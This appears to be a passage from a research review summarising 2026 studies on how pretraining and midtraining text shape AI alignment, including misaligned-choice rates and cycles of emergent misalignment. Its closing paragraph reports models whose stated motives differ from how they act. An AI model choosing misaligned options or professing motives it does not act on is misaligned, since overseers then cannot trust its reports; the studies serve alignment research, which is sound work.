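It's also unclear how persistent the misalignment is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to reverse it almost at once, but that this apparent reversal was largely due to differences in response length. With lengths matched, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. These cycles are evidence against the idea that the first round of fine-tuning permanently determines a model's behaviour.

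### Does alignment text have a lasting effect?

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about AI in a model's training data affects how the model behaves. They trained versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens of text. For one version, they removed most text about AI. For two others, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the data, in which AI systems behaved well in one version and badly in the other. They then gave the models scenarios with an aligned and a misaligned option. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned option before any fine-tuning.

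| Text about AI in training | Scenarios covered by the synthetic documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

All the models then received the same fine-tuning. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on aligned examples chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. But the model trained on misaligned examples also ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one, so early training text doesn't always push the final model in the expected direction.

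The good examples worked almost as well when they were added only in the last 1% of training, with about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. The difference after fine-tuning was about 2 percentage points. The result resembles the effect of late safety text in Lu and colleagues' experiments. The main comparison changed what the models read as well as the order, so it isn't direct evidence of path dependence. Tice and colleagues used one run per condition, simple two-option questions and no reinforcement learning. Their attempt to prevent emergent misalignment with this method failed.

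*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested a situation closer to the running case. Its models assigned trading crews to jobs, either by choosing the cheapest crew or by following a fictional charter that never mentions cost. The models were first trained on documents supporting one of these motives, a stage called midtraining. They were then fine-tuned on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, a 110-billion-parameter model midtrained on documents about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and one midtrained on documents about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

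The same ambiguous data therefore led to different motives, depending on what the model had read before. Choosing the cheapest crew is a much simpler rule than the charter, so simplicity alone didn't determine the result. But the effect of the earlier reading was easy to override. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 examples (2%) with ones that contradicted the earlier motive, charter choices fell from 90% to 13%, and profit choices from 92% to 46%. As in the learning-order experiments, earlier training had the most influence when what the model had learned from it also fitted the later examples.

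The type of later training also mattered. In a smaller model, reading about the charter increased charter choices by 34% after supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, but by only 8% after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Baines and colleagues also report mixed results from AI companies. Anthropic researchers found that some effects of midtraining persisted through reinforcement learning, while OpenAI researchers found that such effects tended to disappear during training for reasoning.

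Baines and colleagues tested several model sizes, but mostly with one run per condition and in one artificial task. They expect that leading AI companies have better methods. Their experiment also shows that what a model says about its motives can differ from how it acts. The models trained with and without the 2% of contradictory examples endorsed the charter about equally often in conversation, but they acted very differently when the motives conflicted.
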